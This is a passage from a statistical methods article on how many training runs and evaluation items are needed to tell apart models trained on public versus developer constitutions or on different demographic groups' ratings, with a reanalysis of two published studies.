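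With a fixed budget, extra raters per item mean fewer items, and the best balance depends on the measure. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated tests with 1,000 items and found that a measure based on average error needed at least 25 raters per item. A measure that counts the items on which each model comes closer to the human ratings worked better with more items and fewer raters. These findings concern evaluation, so they don't show how many raters a training set needs.

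### A different group of participants

New participants add further variation, even if the drafting rules stay the same. In Huang and colleagues' study, participants cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderation. If the votes were spread evenly, each statement received about 139. An agreement rate of 85% would then have a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/139), or 3.0 percentage points.

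The cut-off was a group-aware consensus of 0.723, calculated for two opinion groups. A statement with 85% agreement in both groups scores 0.85² = 0.7225, almost exactly on the line. The groups had 708 and 386 members (more than the 1,002 participants reported, but only the ratio matters here), so the 139 votes would divide into about 90 and 49. The standard errors of the two agreement rates are 3.8 and 5.1 points. For the product of two independent estimates p₁ and p₂, the standard error is approximately

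√(p₂² × SE₁² + p₁² × SE₂²) = √(0.85² × 0.038² + 0.85² × 0.051²) = 0.054.

A statement at the 0.723 cut-off could therefore easily score 0.67 or 0.78 with other participants. The median score was 0.70, so the cut-off lay near the middle of the distribution, where small changes in scores can affect many statements. A statement with a true score of 0.70 would have about a one-in-three chance of passing. The cut-off would also move, because the researchers chose it to keep the 95 most widely supported ideas. Another statement would therefore usually replace one that fell out.

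A bootstrap over participants shows how much the constitution could change:

1. Draw 1,002 participants at random with replacement, keeping all the votes of each person together.
2. Sort them into opinion groups again, recalculate every score and apply the selection rule.
3. Repeat this a thousand times and record how often each statement is selected.

Huang and colleagues published the anonymised votes and their code, so anyone could carry out these steps without training a model. The selection of a statement that appears in nearly every resample depends little on who took part, unlike that of a statement selected about half the time.

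To test whether this affects behaviour, a team can pick several resampled lists at random, have a different drafter turn each into a constitution, and train a model on each constitution. Apart from evaluation noise, the variance of the scores estimates σ_G² + σ_W² + σ_R², where σ_G² is the variance between groups of participants. Several drafts per list and several runs per draft would separate the three terms. The change in behaviour could be small even if the lists differ, because each borderline principle gets only a small share of the draws and may overlap with a principle that stays.

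The same method works for ratings if the team resamples people rather than individual ratings. In a study like Ali and colleagues', where each participant rated five prompt-response pairs, a resample may leave some pairs with no ratings, which changes the training set's size as well as its content.

A bootstrap probably underestimates σ_G because Polis participants also write the statements that others vote on. Resampling can change which of the 275 statements are selected, but it cannot add statements a new group would have written. Measuring that part of the variation requires a second consultation with newly recruited people.

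## How many training runs and evaluation items are needed

To plan a comparison, a team needs to roughly estimate the spread between runs and decide how small a gap it wants to detect.

### Runs per arm

For two arms of equal size, the number of runs needed in each is

R ≥ 2 × [(z_α/2 + z_β) × σ / Δ]²

Here Δ is the true gap the team wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of measured scores between runs of one arm, including σ_R and any evaluation noise that differs between runs. The accepted chance of declaring a gap when none exists is α, usually 5%, so z_α/2 is 1.96. The accepted chance of missing a true gap of size Δ is β, so the power is 1 − β. The value of z_β is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%.

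If each arm has R runs and the standard deviation across runs is σ, the standard error of the gap between arms is σ√(2/R). A measured gap counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 90% of the time, the true gap Δ must be 1.28 standard errors above that threshold, or 3.24 in total. Solving Δ = 3.24 × σ√(2/R) for R gives R ≈ 21σ²/Δ² runs per arm, so halving the true gap quadruples the number of runs needed.

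*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* applies the formula to its own three-seed estimate of σ, 4.4 points. At 90% power, detecting a gap of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs per arm and detecting a gap of 3.2 points takes about 40, both more than the researchers had the resources to run.

The formula assumes σ is known, so it is too optimistic when there are few runs. In practice the team estimates σ from the same runs and uses a t-test, which raises the threshold to 2.78 standard errors with three runs per arm and 4.30 with two. The table gives the number of runs needed for 80% power at the 5% level.

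| True gap | Runs per arm, formula | Runs per arm, t-test | Gap in points if σ is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 63 | 64 | 1 |
| 1σ | 16 | 17 | 2 |
| 2σ | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 3σ | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The correction matters most for large gaps. For a gap of 3σ, the formula gives two runs per arm, but a t-test with that many runs would detect the gap only 39% of the time.

A team can also plan around the probability that one run of method A scores better than one run of method B, which Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) propose in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. This measure suits a developer that will repeat a public consultation once and release the resulting model, because it gives the chance that this model will beat the alternative. They suggest 0.75 as the smallest probability worth claiming. Detecting it takes 29 pairs of runs with error rates of 5% for both false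 alarms and misses. For normally distributed scores with equal spreads, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of about 0.95σ.

### The limits of very small studies

One run per arm gives no estimate of σ, so the team cannot tell how its gap compares with the noise. Bouthillier and colleagues simulated such comparisons using the variation they had measured on five machine-learning tasks. When they accepted any gap at least as large as a typical published improvement, single runs produced false alarms about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the differences worth claiming.

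Repeating one arm once is a useful check, but it can only weaken a claim that the arms differ. If two models trained on the same public input differ by more than the gap between the arms, the gap is weak evidence. Close agreement between the two models may be luck, because the 95% interval for the run-to-run standard deviation σ from two runs extends from 0.45 to 32 times the observed value.

These intervals assume normally distributed scores, so (R − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom, where s is the observed standard deviation. The table shows how the uncertainty affects a study that aims to detect a 6.3-point gap with 90% power, given an observed standard deviation of 4.4 points.

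| Runs used to estimate σ | 95% interval for σ | Runs per arm the study could need |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 to 27.7 points | 3 to 405 |
| 5 | 2.6 to 12.6 points | 4 to 85 |
| 10 | 3.0 to 8.0 points | 5 to 35 |
| 20 | 3.3 to 6.4 points | 6 to 22 |

The figure of 11 runs per arm is little more than a guess because it rests on three runs. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, a tutorial on reinforcement learning, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) show that estimates of σ from small pilots can be misleading. With five pilot runs, an estimate that is 40% too low is not unusual. A team that wanted 80% power to detect a gap of 0.9σ would then plan 7 runs per arm instead of the 17 it needed, and its actual power would be roughly 48%. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main study than the formula gives.

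Having few runs also limits how strong the evidence can be. An exact permutation test computes how often randomly reassigning the runs to the two arms would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. With three runs per arm, there are 20 possible assignments. Even if every run in one arm beats every run in the other, swapping the arms gives an equally large gap in the opposite direction, so the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 2/20, or 0.10. The minimum is 0.029 with four runs per arm (70 assignments) and 0.008 with five (252 assignments).

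A t-test can give a much smaller p-value with three runs per arm, but only because it assumes a normal distribution, and three runs are too few to check that assumption. The assumption is doubtful for a recipe that occasionally fails badly, as the Greek one may. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* instead used a permutation test across 15 trained models and obtained p = 0.0008 for its 6.9-point difference between recipes. The same test on two groups of five models could not have given a p-value that small.

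### Runs that share their luck

Additional runs improve precision only if they are independent. Suppose a team generates one set of rewritten answers and AI judgements from a constitution, then reuses it in every run and changes only the seed of the final training stage. All the models share whatever chance variation went into that dataset. Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of an average of k runs, where each run has variance V and the average correlation between runs is ρ:

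V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k

As the number of runs k grows, the variance of their mean approaches ρV instead of zero, where V is the variance of a single run and ρ is the correlation between runs. With a correlation of 0.5, the mean of even an unlimited number of runs is only as precise as the mean of two independent ones. The observed spread between runs also leaves out the variation they share, so the result looks more certain than it is.

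Bouthillier and colleagues tested how much this matters by training models for image recognition, text classification and protein binding. In the ideal procedure, every run had its own search for good hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). In the faster versions, they searched once and reused the settings. When they varied only the initial weights, as many studies do, 100 runs were at best about as precise as two ideal runs. When they varied everything except the settings, 100 runs were about as precise as 2 to 100 ideal runs, depending on the task. The faster procedure took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 for the ideal one.

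For constitutional training, each run should draw its own principles, sample its own responses, and use a new data order and new starting values for the adapter. Generating the text again adds compute to each run, but reusing it would make the extra runs less informative. The settings can stay fixed if the claim concerns one recipe, but a learning rate tuned on one arm's data may favour that arm, and adding runs will not remove this bias. The team should choose the settings before training either arm or tune both in the same way.

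Bouthillier and colleagues also recommend giving both arms the same seeds and comparing the runs in pairs. They argue that this cannot hurt, but it can reduce statistical power when there are few runs. A paired t-test on three pairs has a threshold of 4.30 standard errors, compared with 2.78 for an unpaired test on the same six runs. The run shifts in the two arms would need a correlation of nearly 0.6 to offset the higher threshold. With ten pairs, a correlation of about 0.14 is enough.

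### Dividing a budget between runs and items

Adding items or sampling more answers per item is often the easiest improvement, but it helps less when the claim is about training. In an example from Miller with 198 items, sampling ten answers per item instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gap between two finished models from 13.2 to 7.5 points. If the claim is instead about two constitutions, with one run per arm and assuming σ_R is known to be 2 points, adding the run term raises these figures to 15.5 and 11.0.

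To find the best balance, let c_run be the cost of training one model and c_item the cost of having it answer one item and grading the result. Let σ_item² be the per-item noise that differs between runs. In the variance formula for a gap, this is σ_IR² + σ_S²/K. An arm with R runs and n items costs R(c_run + n × c_item) and contributes (σ_R² + σ_item²/n)/R to the variance. For a fixed budget, the team should therefore make this product as small as possible:

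(σ_R² + σ_item²/n) × (c_run + n × c_item)

Multiplied out, it has two terms that depend on n. One is σ_R² × c_item × n, which grows with the number of items, and the other is σ_item² × c_run/n, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal:

n = √[c_run × σ_item² / (c_item × σ_R²)]

The best number of evaluation items per model does not depend on the total budget, so a team with more money should train more models and test each on the same number of items.

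Suppose training one model costs as much as answering 10,000 items, σ_item is 35 points and σ_R is 2. The best number of items is then 100 × 35/2, or 1,750. This number does not have to be exact, because using half or twice as many items raises the cost of a given precision by only about 6%. If σ_R were 0.2, the best number would be 17,500. Very small tests can give unreliable rankings. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when it was expanded from 36 samples to 500.

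The rule fails when all runs answer the same items and the claim also covers other items. The variance then also includes σ_I²/n, which more runs do not reduce. Suppose σ_I is 30 points in the same example and the team wants to detect a 2-point gap with 80% power. The standard error must be at most 2/2.8, or 0.714 points. With 1,750 items, the choice of items alone contributes 0.717 points, so adding runs cannot bring the standard error low enough.

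| Items, shared by all runs | Runs per arm for a 2-point gap | Total cost, in item answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,750 | Impossible | |
| 2,000 | 155 | 3,720,000 |
| 3,000 | 43 | 1,118,000 |
| 7,000 | 22 | 748,000 |
| 15,000 | 19 | 950,000 |

A team with enough items can do better by giving each pair of runs, one from each arm, its own random set of items. The choice of items then varies from pair to pair and averages out like the other noise. In this example, 19 pairs with 2,000 items each would be enough. This would require 456,000 answers and 38,000 independent items in total.

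### A planning procedure

A team can combine these calculations into a procedure. Suppose it wants to compare bias under a public constitution and a developer's constitution.

1. Train a pilot group of models in one arm only. Ten runs of the public arm have a standard deviation of 2.0 points.
2. Compare that arm with itself. Split the ten runs into two groups of five in many different ways and apply the planned test to each split. If it reports a significant difference in clearly more than 5% of splits, something is wrong with the test.
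3. Choose the smallest gap that would matter to someone using the result, here 3 points.
4. Calculate the number of runs with a cautious value of σ. The upper end of a one-sided 80% confidence interval from ten runs is 1.29 times the observed value, or 2.6 points, which gives 13 runs per arm. The observed value of 2.0 would have given about eight.
5. Set the number of items with the cost formula, then raise it if the claim extends beyond the benchmark.
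6. Average each run's score over the items and compare the 13 averages in one arm with the 13 in the other. Welch's t-test is suitable because it allows the arms to have different spreads.

Comparing an arm with itself is useful because identical methods can easily appear to differ. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), researchers trained ten models with one configuration, changing only the seed, and divided them into two groups of five. A t-test averaged over the whole course of training gave p = 0.0016. Colas and colleagues obtained p = 0.031 when they compared two sets of five runs of the same algorithm.

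They measured the false-alarm rate by repeatedly splitting 42 runs of one algorithm into two groups. With five runs per group, Welch's test gave false alarms slightly more than 5% of the time. A test based on bootstrap confidence intervals did so about 10% of the time, and they advise against using it with fewer than 20 runs. An item-level test would also give too many false alarms if σ_R is large.

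Running the pilot in only one arm also keeps a team from choosing its number of runs based on the gap seen in the pilot. Colas and colleagues ran a pilot with five runs of each of two algorithms and found a large gap that was not significant (p = 0.1). If the true gap were as large as the observed one, their test would miss it 51% of the time with five runs per algorithm and 19% of the time with ten. They used ten and got p = 0.0037. But the gap in a small pilot can be much larger than the true one, and teams are more likely to follow up pilots that look promising. A team that tests the pilot, adds runs only if the result is disappointing and then tests all the runs together also raises its false alarm rate above 5%. A one-arm pilot measures the spread between runs without revealing a gap, so the team can usually keep those runs for the main comparison.

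### Several outcomes at once

When a bias test reports each social category separately, a team can account for the multiple tests with the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. With nine categories, each test has to reach p < 0.0056, and the number of runs needed for 80% power rises by about two-thirds. By the basic formula, detecting a 1σ gap in one category takes 27 runs per arm instead of 16. The smallest p-value an exact permutation test can produce with five runs per arm is 0.008, so it needs at least six per arm to reach this threshold.

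A different permutation test avoids that minimum and uses the fact that category scores often move together. The team divides each category's gap by its standard error and records the largest of the nine values, then repeats this for every rearrangement of the runs. The p-value is the share of arrangements whose largest value is at least as large as the observed one. Because this is a single test, four runs per arm can still produce a p-value of 0.029.

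Naming one main outcome in advance is even simpler. The team can test the overall bias score at the 5% level and report the category scores as exploratory, with their intervals.

### Claims of "no difference"

A non-significant gap does not show that two arms are the same, as Colas and colleagues also warn. This matters when a team claims that training on public input does not reduce general ability. With three runs per arm, a significance test would usually miss a loss of 1σ.

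To support such a claim, the team first chooses a margin M, the largest difference it is willing to call negligible. It then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −M and +M. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a gap above M and the other to rule out a gap below −M. If the true gap is zero, the number of runs needed is

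R ≥ 2 × [(z_α + z_β/2) × σ / M]²

With α at 5% and 80% power, z_α is 1.645 and z_β/2 is 1.28. A margin of 1σ therefore requires about 18 runs per arm, and a margin of 0.5σ requires about 69. The team needs more runs if the true gap is small but not zero.

Suppose σ is 2 points and the margin is 3. Nine runs per arm are enough if the arms are truly equal. With three runs per arm and an observed standard deviation of 2, the 90% interval extends 3.5 points on either side of the measured gap, so it would not fit within the margin even if the measured gap were zero.

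The margin has to be based on how the model will be used, and the team should set it before seeing the results. Otherwise, the team could choose whatever margin its interval satisfies.

### Cheaper substitutes for repeated runs

The compute for one run on a large model may be enough to train dozens of small ones. How well the small models predict the large one's behaviour depends on the test. Heineman and colleagues used models with 150 million weights to predict which of two pretraining datasets would give a better model with 1 billion weights. The predictions were right for 93% of pairs on ARC Easy, a set of science questions, but only 55% on SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations. These comparisons concerned pretraining data, so they are only indirect evidence about constitutions. The noise in small models may also differ from the noise in the large one, since σ_R differed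 about tenfold between two sizes of BERT in Jordan's experiments.

**Adapters.** LoRA changes far fewer weights than full fine-tuning, so the same budget usually allows more runs. The result applies to the LoRA recipe, so it is most convincing when the final model will also use LoRA. If the developer plans to update all the weights instead, both the effect of the constitution and σ_R could be different.

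**Pooled estimates.** A team that trains several variants can combine their spreads into one estimate:

s² = Σ(Rⱼ − 1)sⱼ² / Σ(Rⱼ − 1)

Here Rⱼ and sⱼ are the number of runs and the standard deviation for variant j. Three runs of each of five constitutions give as precise an estimate of σ as 11 runs of a single constitution. If the pooled estimate is 2 points, the 95% interval for σ is 1.4 to 3.5 points, and a gap between two further single runs has to exceed 6.3 points to be significant. Pooling assumes that σ is the same for every variant. Preference labels with more disagreement may produce less stable models, so before pooling, the team should check whether one variant's scores vary much more than the others'.

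Heineman and colleagues propose estimating noise from the final checkpoints, which are copies of a single model saved towards the end of training. In their 1-billion-parameter models, benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between late checkpoints also tended to vary more between seeds (R² = 0.82) and data orders (R² = 0.86). This method requires no extra training and can help a team choose a stable benchmark.

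It does not provide a value for σ_R. A high correlation across benchmarks shows which scores are noisier, but the two kinds of noise could still differ by any constant factor. All the checkpoints also come from one run and share its initial values and early history, so a shift that affects the whole run does not affect their spread. The problem is probably worse in fine-tuning, where runs are short and the learning rate often falls close to zero by the end. Late checkpoints may then be almost identical while separate runs differ by several points.

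Averaging the scores of late checkpoints is a safer way to use them because it removes some noise from each run. When Heineman and colleagues did this for both the small and large models, the share of correct predictions for the 30-benchmark average rose from 68.9% to 71.3%.

Heineman and colleagues made scores less noisy by replacing right-or-wrong marks with the probability a model gave to the correct answer, measured in bits per byte of text. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, the ratio of the spread between models to the fluctuation between checkpoints rose from 2.0 to 41.8. A bias test could similarly record the probability of the stereotyped answer instead of whether the model chose it. The two kinds of score can disagree, so a team that cares about what users read should confirm the result on sampled answers.

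### When repeated training seems unaffordable

Some teams cannot train a dozen models per arm. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* used a machine with eight modern graphics processors, which was still not enough for 11 runs per arm. A developer that trains a frontier model with reinforcement learning may be unable to do even a second run.

Often, however, the team has enough runs but spreads them over too many comparisons. With 12 runs, a team can test 12 constitutions once each, which gives 66 possible comparisons but no estimate of noise. It could instead test two constitutions six times each, with about 88% power to detect a gap of 2σ. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports that its seed control took one additional training run, which its researchers did after building five more datasets to fix a problem that was mostly noise. They advise running the control before any other experiment.

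A team that can train only three runs per arm can still report the gap with a 95% interval. For a measured gap of 3 points and a standard deviation of 2, that interval runs from −1.5 to 7.5. Publishing every run's score, seed and recipe lets other teams add runs and combine the results. A developer with only one run per arm can test the same constitutions with repeated training runs on a smaller open model, and report the large-model result as a single case that covers only the two models it trained.

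## Two published comparisons measured against the noise floor

Collective Constitutional AI, a study of public input into model training, used one training run per arm. Ali and colleagues also trained one model per arm, but on seven base models, which makes their results easier to separate from noise.

### One public and one developer constitution

Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults, matched to the adult population by age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. The resulting "Public" constitution shares about half its concepts with the "Standard" one, which Anthropic had published and used to fine-tune its Claude models. The Public constitution puts more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. More than half of its principles encourage good behaviour, while the Standard constitution more often discourages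 bad behaviour.

The two models shared pretraining data, human labels for helpfulness, training prompts, hyperparameters, number of training steps and seeds. The researchers also tested Claude Instant 1.2, a commercial model with the same architecture, to check that their training had worked.

| Measure | Public model | Standard model | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, MMLU | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
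| Mathematics, GSM8K | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness, Elo rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harm comparison, Elo rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

On the bias benchmark BBQ, the Public model had lower bias scores than the Standard model in all nine social categories, with a comparatively large drop for disability. OpinionQA compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of US political groups. On this benchmark, the Public model was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers concluded that public participation can "reduce bias without sacrificing performance".

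### Reading the harm rating

It is unclear which model did better on the harm comparison. The results table labels the measure "harmfulness", which would make the Standard model the more harmful one. The text calls it "harmlessness", which would make the Standard model safer, but then takes the gap to mean that people found that model slightly more helpful. The conclusion describes the two models as equivalent.

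The main text also does not define the ± values, but the number of human choices suggests that they are standard errors. Raters made 500 choices for each pair of models, so a direct comparison between two similar models has a standard error of 15.5 Elo. Adding the indirect evidence from their contests with the third model reduces it to 12.7. If ±8.9 is one standard error for each model, the difference between two models has a standard error of √(8.9² + 8.9²), or 12.6, which is almost the same. A 95% interval for each model would be about twice as wide.

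On that reading, the 22-point gap is 1.75 standard errors, with p ≈ 0.08, but Huang and colleagues call the result "only just statistically significant". They may have compared the Standard model's rating with Claude Instant's fixed value of 0, which would leave out the uncertainty in Claude Instant's results. A gap of 22 Elo corresponds to winning 266 of 500 direct choices, fewer than the 272 needed for significance. Chance variation in the raters' choices could therefore explain the gap even without any variation from retraining.

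### How much retraining noise each gap can absorb

With one run per arm, a gap must exceed 1.96 × √2 × σ_R, or 2.77σ_R, to be significant. Dividing a measured gap by 2.77 therefore gives the largest σ_R at which the gap would still be significant, if there were no other noise.

| Measure | Gap between Public and Standard | Largest σ_R at which the gap stands out |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.1 points | 0.04 points |
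| GSM8K | 0.4 points | 0.14 points |
| OpinionQA | 2 to 3 points | 0.7 to 1.1 points |
| Helpfulness | 2 Elo | 0.7 Elo |
| Harm comparison | 22 Elo | 7.9 Elo, or about 1.1 points of win rate |
| BBQ, for each point of gap in a category | 1 point | 0.36 points |

The refusal study by Chang and colleagues suggested a σ_R of about 2.1 points for the safety-training seed. If OpinionQA scores varied that much, a gap would have to exceed 5.8 points to stand out from the noise, and the observed gap of 2 to 3 points would be well below that. The same threshold would apply to each BBQ category. These thresholds are only guides, because nobody has published σ_R for either test on this base model.

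The claim for MMLU and GSM8K is that the models perform equally well, and a small observed gap is not enough to establish that. If σ_R were 1 point, the 95% interval for the true MMLU gap would extend at least 2.8 points on either side of the observed 0.1. The result would be compatible with either no loss of knowledge or a loss of two points.

### Nine categories from one pair of runs

The bias result looks stronger because all nine categories favour the same model. If the categories were independent and each was equally likely to favour either model, the probability of complete agreement would be 2 × (1/2)⁹, or 0.004. But all nine gaps come from the same two models, so anything that shifts a whole run affects them together.

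The table shows how quickly the evidence weakens as the gaps become more correlated. Its values are calculated assuming that the constitutions have no effect and that the nine gaps follow a joint normal distribution with the same correlation between every pair.

| Correlation between category gaps | Chance that all nine point the same way |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 48% |

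A correlation of 0.5 would arise if the shift common to all categories varied as much as the shifts specific to each one.

BBQ's scoring makes a common shift plausible. Many of its questions leave out the information needed to answer them, so the correct answer is that it cannot be determined. The benchmark's usual bias score for these questions is

(1 − accuracy) × (2b − 1),

where b is the share of stereotyped choices among the answers that do pick a person. Suppose b is 0.6 in every category and the model picks a person on 20% of questions. Its bias score is then 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. If retraining made it pick a person on only 15% of questions, the score would fall to 0.03 in every category, although the model's choices between people would be just as stereotyped as before.

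Some evidence suggests that the Public model did decline more often. Huang and colleagues believe its OpinionQA scores were lower because it refused more often to give an opinion, which they attribute to the principles about impartiality. If those principles also made it decline more often on BBQ, the lower bias would be a real effect of the constitution. It would still be one effect appearing in nine categories, so the probability of 0.004 would not apply.

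Claude Instant is a rough point of comparison because it has the same architecture and pretraining data as the Standard model, and Anthropic used the Standard constitution for its Claude models. The Public model was less biased than Claude Instant in only six of the nine categories. In the other three, the Public model was less biased than the Standard model, but Claude Instant was no more biased than the Public model. The gap between the Standard model and Claude Instant in those three categories was therefore at least as large as the gap between the Standard and Public models, which was credited to public input. Product features added to Claude Instant may explain part of this, and the researchers warn that the comparison is not controlled.

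The large drop for disability fits the Public constitution's principle about accessibility. If Huang and colleagues had predicted before testing that disability would show the largest drop, they would have had a one-in-nine chance of being right by luck. But they present the link as a possible explanation of the result, and they could also have matched other categories to a principle, since the Public constitution asks for unbiased responses in general.

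### The researchers' case for the constitution

Huang and colleagues argue that any difference between the models must come from the constitution, because they changed nothing else. The constitution was their only deliberate change, but training runs still vary when they share seeds, so another pair of runs could have produced a different gap.

They also argue that the changes in behaviour match the content of the constitutions. Two of the researchers read both documents and wrote prompts likely to bring out differences. The Public model tended to agree with principles found only in the Public constitution, while the Standard model tended to disagree or reply that it did not make value judgements. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained the scientific evidence and the Standard model refused to answer. When asked whether to legalise murder, the Public model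 advised against it and the Standard model declined to discuss it.

Evidence of this kind could be more convincing than a bias score, because random variation in training has no particular tendency to reproduce the public's principles. But the examples share a pattern in which the Public model engages with the question and the Standard model declines. They may therefore reflect a single difference in how readily the models refuse, which Chang and colleagues found to vary with the training seed. The examples are also reported without blind ratings or counts to show how typical they are.

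A general change in willingness to answer does not fully explain the results, though, because the Public model answered contested factual questions more readily but declined more often when asked for political opinions. A constitution that stresses objectivity could produce both tendencies, which makes the researchers' explanation more plausible, although they proposed it after seeing the results.

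Kyrychenko and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had investigated how far a model trained on a constitution follows each of its principles. Researchers could test this for public input by having raters judge how well each response follows each principle, without knowing which model wrote it. With several runs per constitution, they could check whether models trained on the Public constitution consistently follow its distinctive principles better.

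### Models tuned on different groups' ratings

Ali and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 participants, covering 1,761 prompt-response pairs on gender-related topics. Each pair had 3.1 raters on average, and raters disagreed in about 85% of cases. The researchers trained separate models with DPO on the toxicity and emotional awareness ratings. GPT-4o mini then scored the models' responses, from 0 to 1 for toxicity and as either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with its scores 85% of the time on average.

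In the first experiment, each arm used ratings from one demographic group, and the two arms had equal numbers of ratings. Averaged over the seven base models, models trained on liberal participants' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings (p = 0.010). The gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was 0.046 (p = 0.001). Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's (p = 0.002).

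These gaps are consistent with the ratings. Men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did, and conservative and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did. Training on a stricter group's ratings could plausibly change a model more. The gaps also appeared only on the quality that each pair of models was trained on. On the other quality, the three comparisons gave p-values of 0.86, 0.50 and 0.88. There is no reason to expect retraining noise to affect only the trained quality, so this pattern supports the researchers' interpretation.

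Two further experiments changed how the researchers encoded the toxicity ratings. The table shows the average change in toxicity from the untuned models.

| Encoding of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating kept, 5-point scale | −0.242 |
| Every rating kept, 3-point scale | −0.225 |
| Every rating kept, binary scale without neutral ratings | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each pair | −0.229 |
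| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only pairs on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote changed toxicity by 0.084, more than any of the three demographic contrasts did. In a fourth experiment, which compared training methods, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, reduced it by 0.020 when models were trained on both qualities together.

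Some of the differences between encodings may come from the amount of data. Requiring full agreement discarded about 85% of the pairs, and the binary scale discarded all neutral ratings. But the number of labels cannot explain every difference, because averaging and majority voting both give one label per pair, yet averaging reduced toxicity by 0.071 more. With about three raters and five possible ratings, there will often be no majority. The researchers broke ties at random, which may be why majority voting did barely better than using one rater's rating.

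### Seven base models in place of repeated runs

Ali and colleagues report no repeated seeds. Their supplement lists one model per condition for each base model. Whether the seven base models can make up for this depends on how the analysis treats them.

Let dᵢ be the gap between two arms on base model i:

dᵢ = δ + bᵢ + (r₁ᵢ − r₂ᵢ) + eᵢ

Here δ is the average effect, bᵢ is how much the effect differs on this base model, r₁ᵢ and r₂ᵢ are the two run shifts, and eᵢ is evaluation noise. If the base model is the unit of analysis, the study has seven values of d. Each includes its own pair of run shifts, so the spread of the seven values reflects both run-to-run variation and real differences between base models. The standard error of their average then accounts for both.

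An analysis that treats each response as an independent unit ignores the shifts between runs. Suppose seven pairs of models each answer 500 prompts, σ_R is 2 points, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 35 points. Treating all 3,500 differences as independent gives a standard error of 0.6 points. The run shifts add 2 × 2²/7, or 1.1, to the variance of the average gap, which raises the true standard error to 1.2 points. If there were no real effect, such a study would find a significant gap about a third of the time.

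Ali and colleagues used a random-effects meta-analysis, which lies between these two approaches. It first calculates the effect on each base model, then averages the effects with weights

1 / (σᵢ² + τ²),

where σᵢ² is the variance within base model i and τ² is the additional variance between base models. With one run per condition, σᵢ² cannot include run-to-run variation, but τ² can, because each base model's result has its own run shifts. The base model is therefore effectively the unit, provided that the estimate of τ² is accurate.

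Seven base models give only a rough estimate of τ². If their results happen to be similar, the estimate can be zero, and the standard error then reflects only the variation within base models. The usual p-values also ignore the uncertainty in τ². Using a t distribution with six degrees of freedom roughly corrects for this and raises the three demographic p-values from 0.010, 0.001 and 0.002 to about 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02. On the other hand, the formula for comparing two arms treats them as independent. Both arms use the same base models, so their results probably rise and fall together. If so, the formula overstates the standard error.

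A sign test would avoid estimating τ². The researchers describe the demographic effects as consistent across the seven base models. If this means that all seven gaps had the same sign, each contrast has p = 2/2⁷, or 0.016. They published the results for each base model online, so others can check the signs.

If run-to-run variation were the only source of noise, the standard error of the average gap would be σ_R × √(2/7), and a gap above 1.05σ_R would be significant. The table compares this threshold with the one for a single base model. All figures are in points, with scores on a 0-to-1 scale converted to a 0-to-100 scale.

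| Comparison | Average gap | Largest σ_R with seven base models | Largest σ_R with one base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative raters | 4.9 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| White and Black raters | 4.6 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Female and male raters | 3.5 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Every rating and majority vote | 8.4 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| 5-point and binary scales | 4.4 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Every rating and average rating | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

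With a σ_R of 2.1 points, all but the last of these gaps would be distinguishable from retraining noise. On a single base model, only the gap between keeping every rating and majority voting would be distinguishable. If σ_R is nearer the 3.9 points estimated for the widest case found by Fraser and colleagues, the gap between female and male raters would be within the noise.

The reported p-values for the rating scales are puzzling. The 4.4-point gap between the 5-point and binary scales has p = 0.0141, and the 1.7-point gap between the 5-point and 3-point scales has p = 0.0140. The text calls the smaller gap marginal, so one of these values may be a misprint.

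### What one base model could have suggested

The supplement includes every fine-tuned model's MMLU score on 1,000 questions. Training on ratings of emotional awareness should not systematically improve general knowledge, so these scores are a useful comparison.

| Base model | Liberal raters | Conservative raters | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3% | 57.5% | +2.8 |
| Guanaco-3B | 23.8% | 22.0% | +1.8 |
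| Deep-Reasoning-Llama-3.2-3B | 53.1% | 52.8% | +0.3 |
| WizardVicuna-3B | 23.5% | 23.2% | +0.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.2% | 55.8% | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.9% | 40.6% | −1.7 |
| Wizard-Vicuna-7B | 30.3% | 33.0% | −2.7 |

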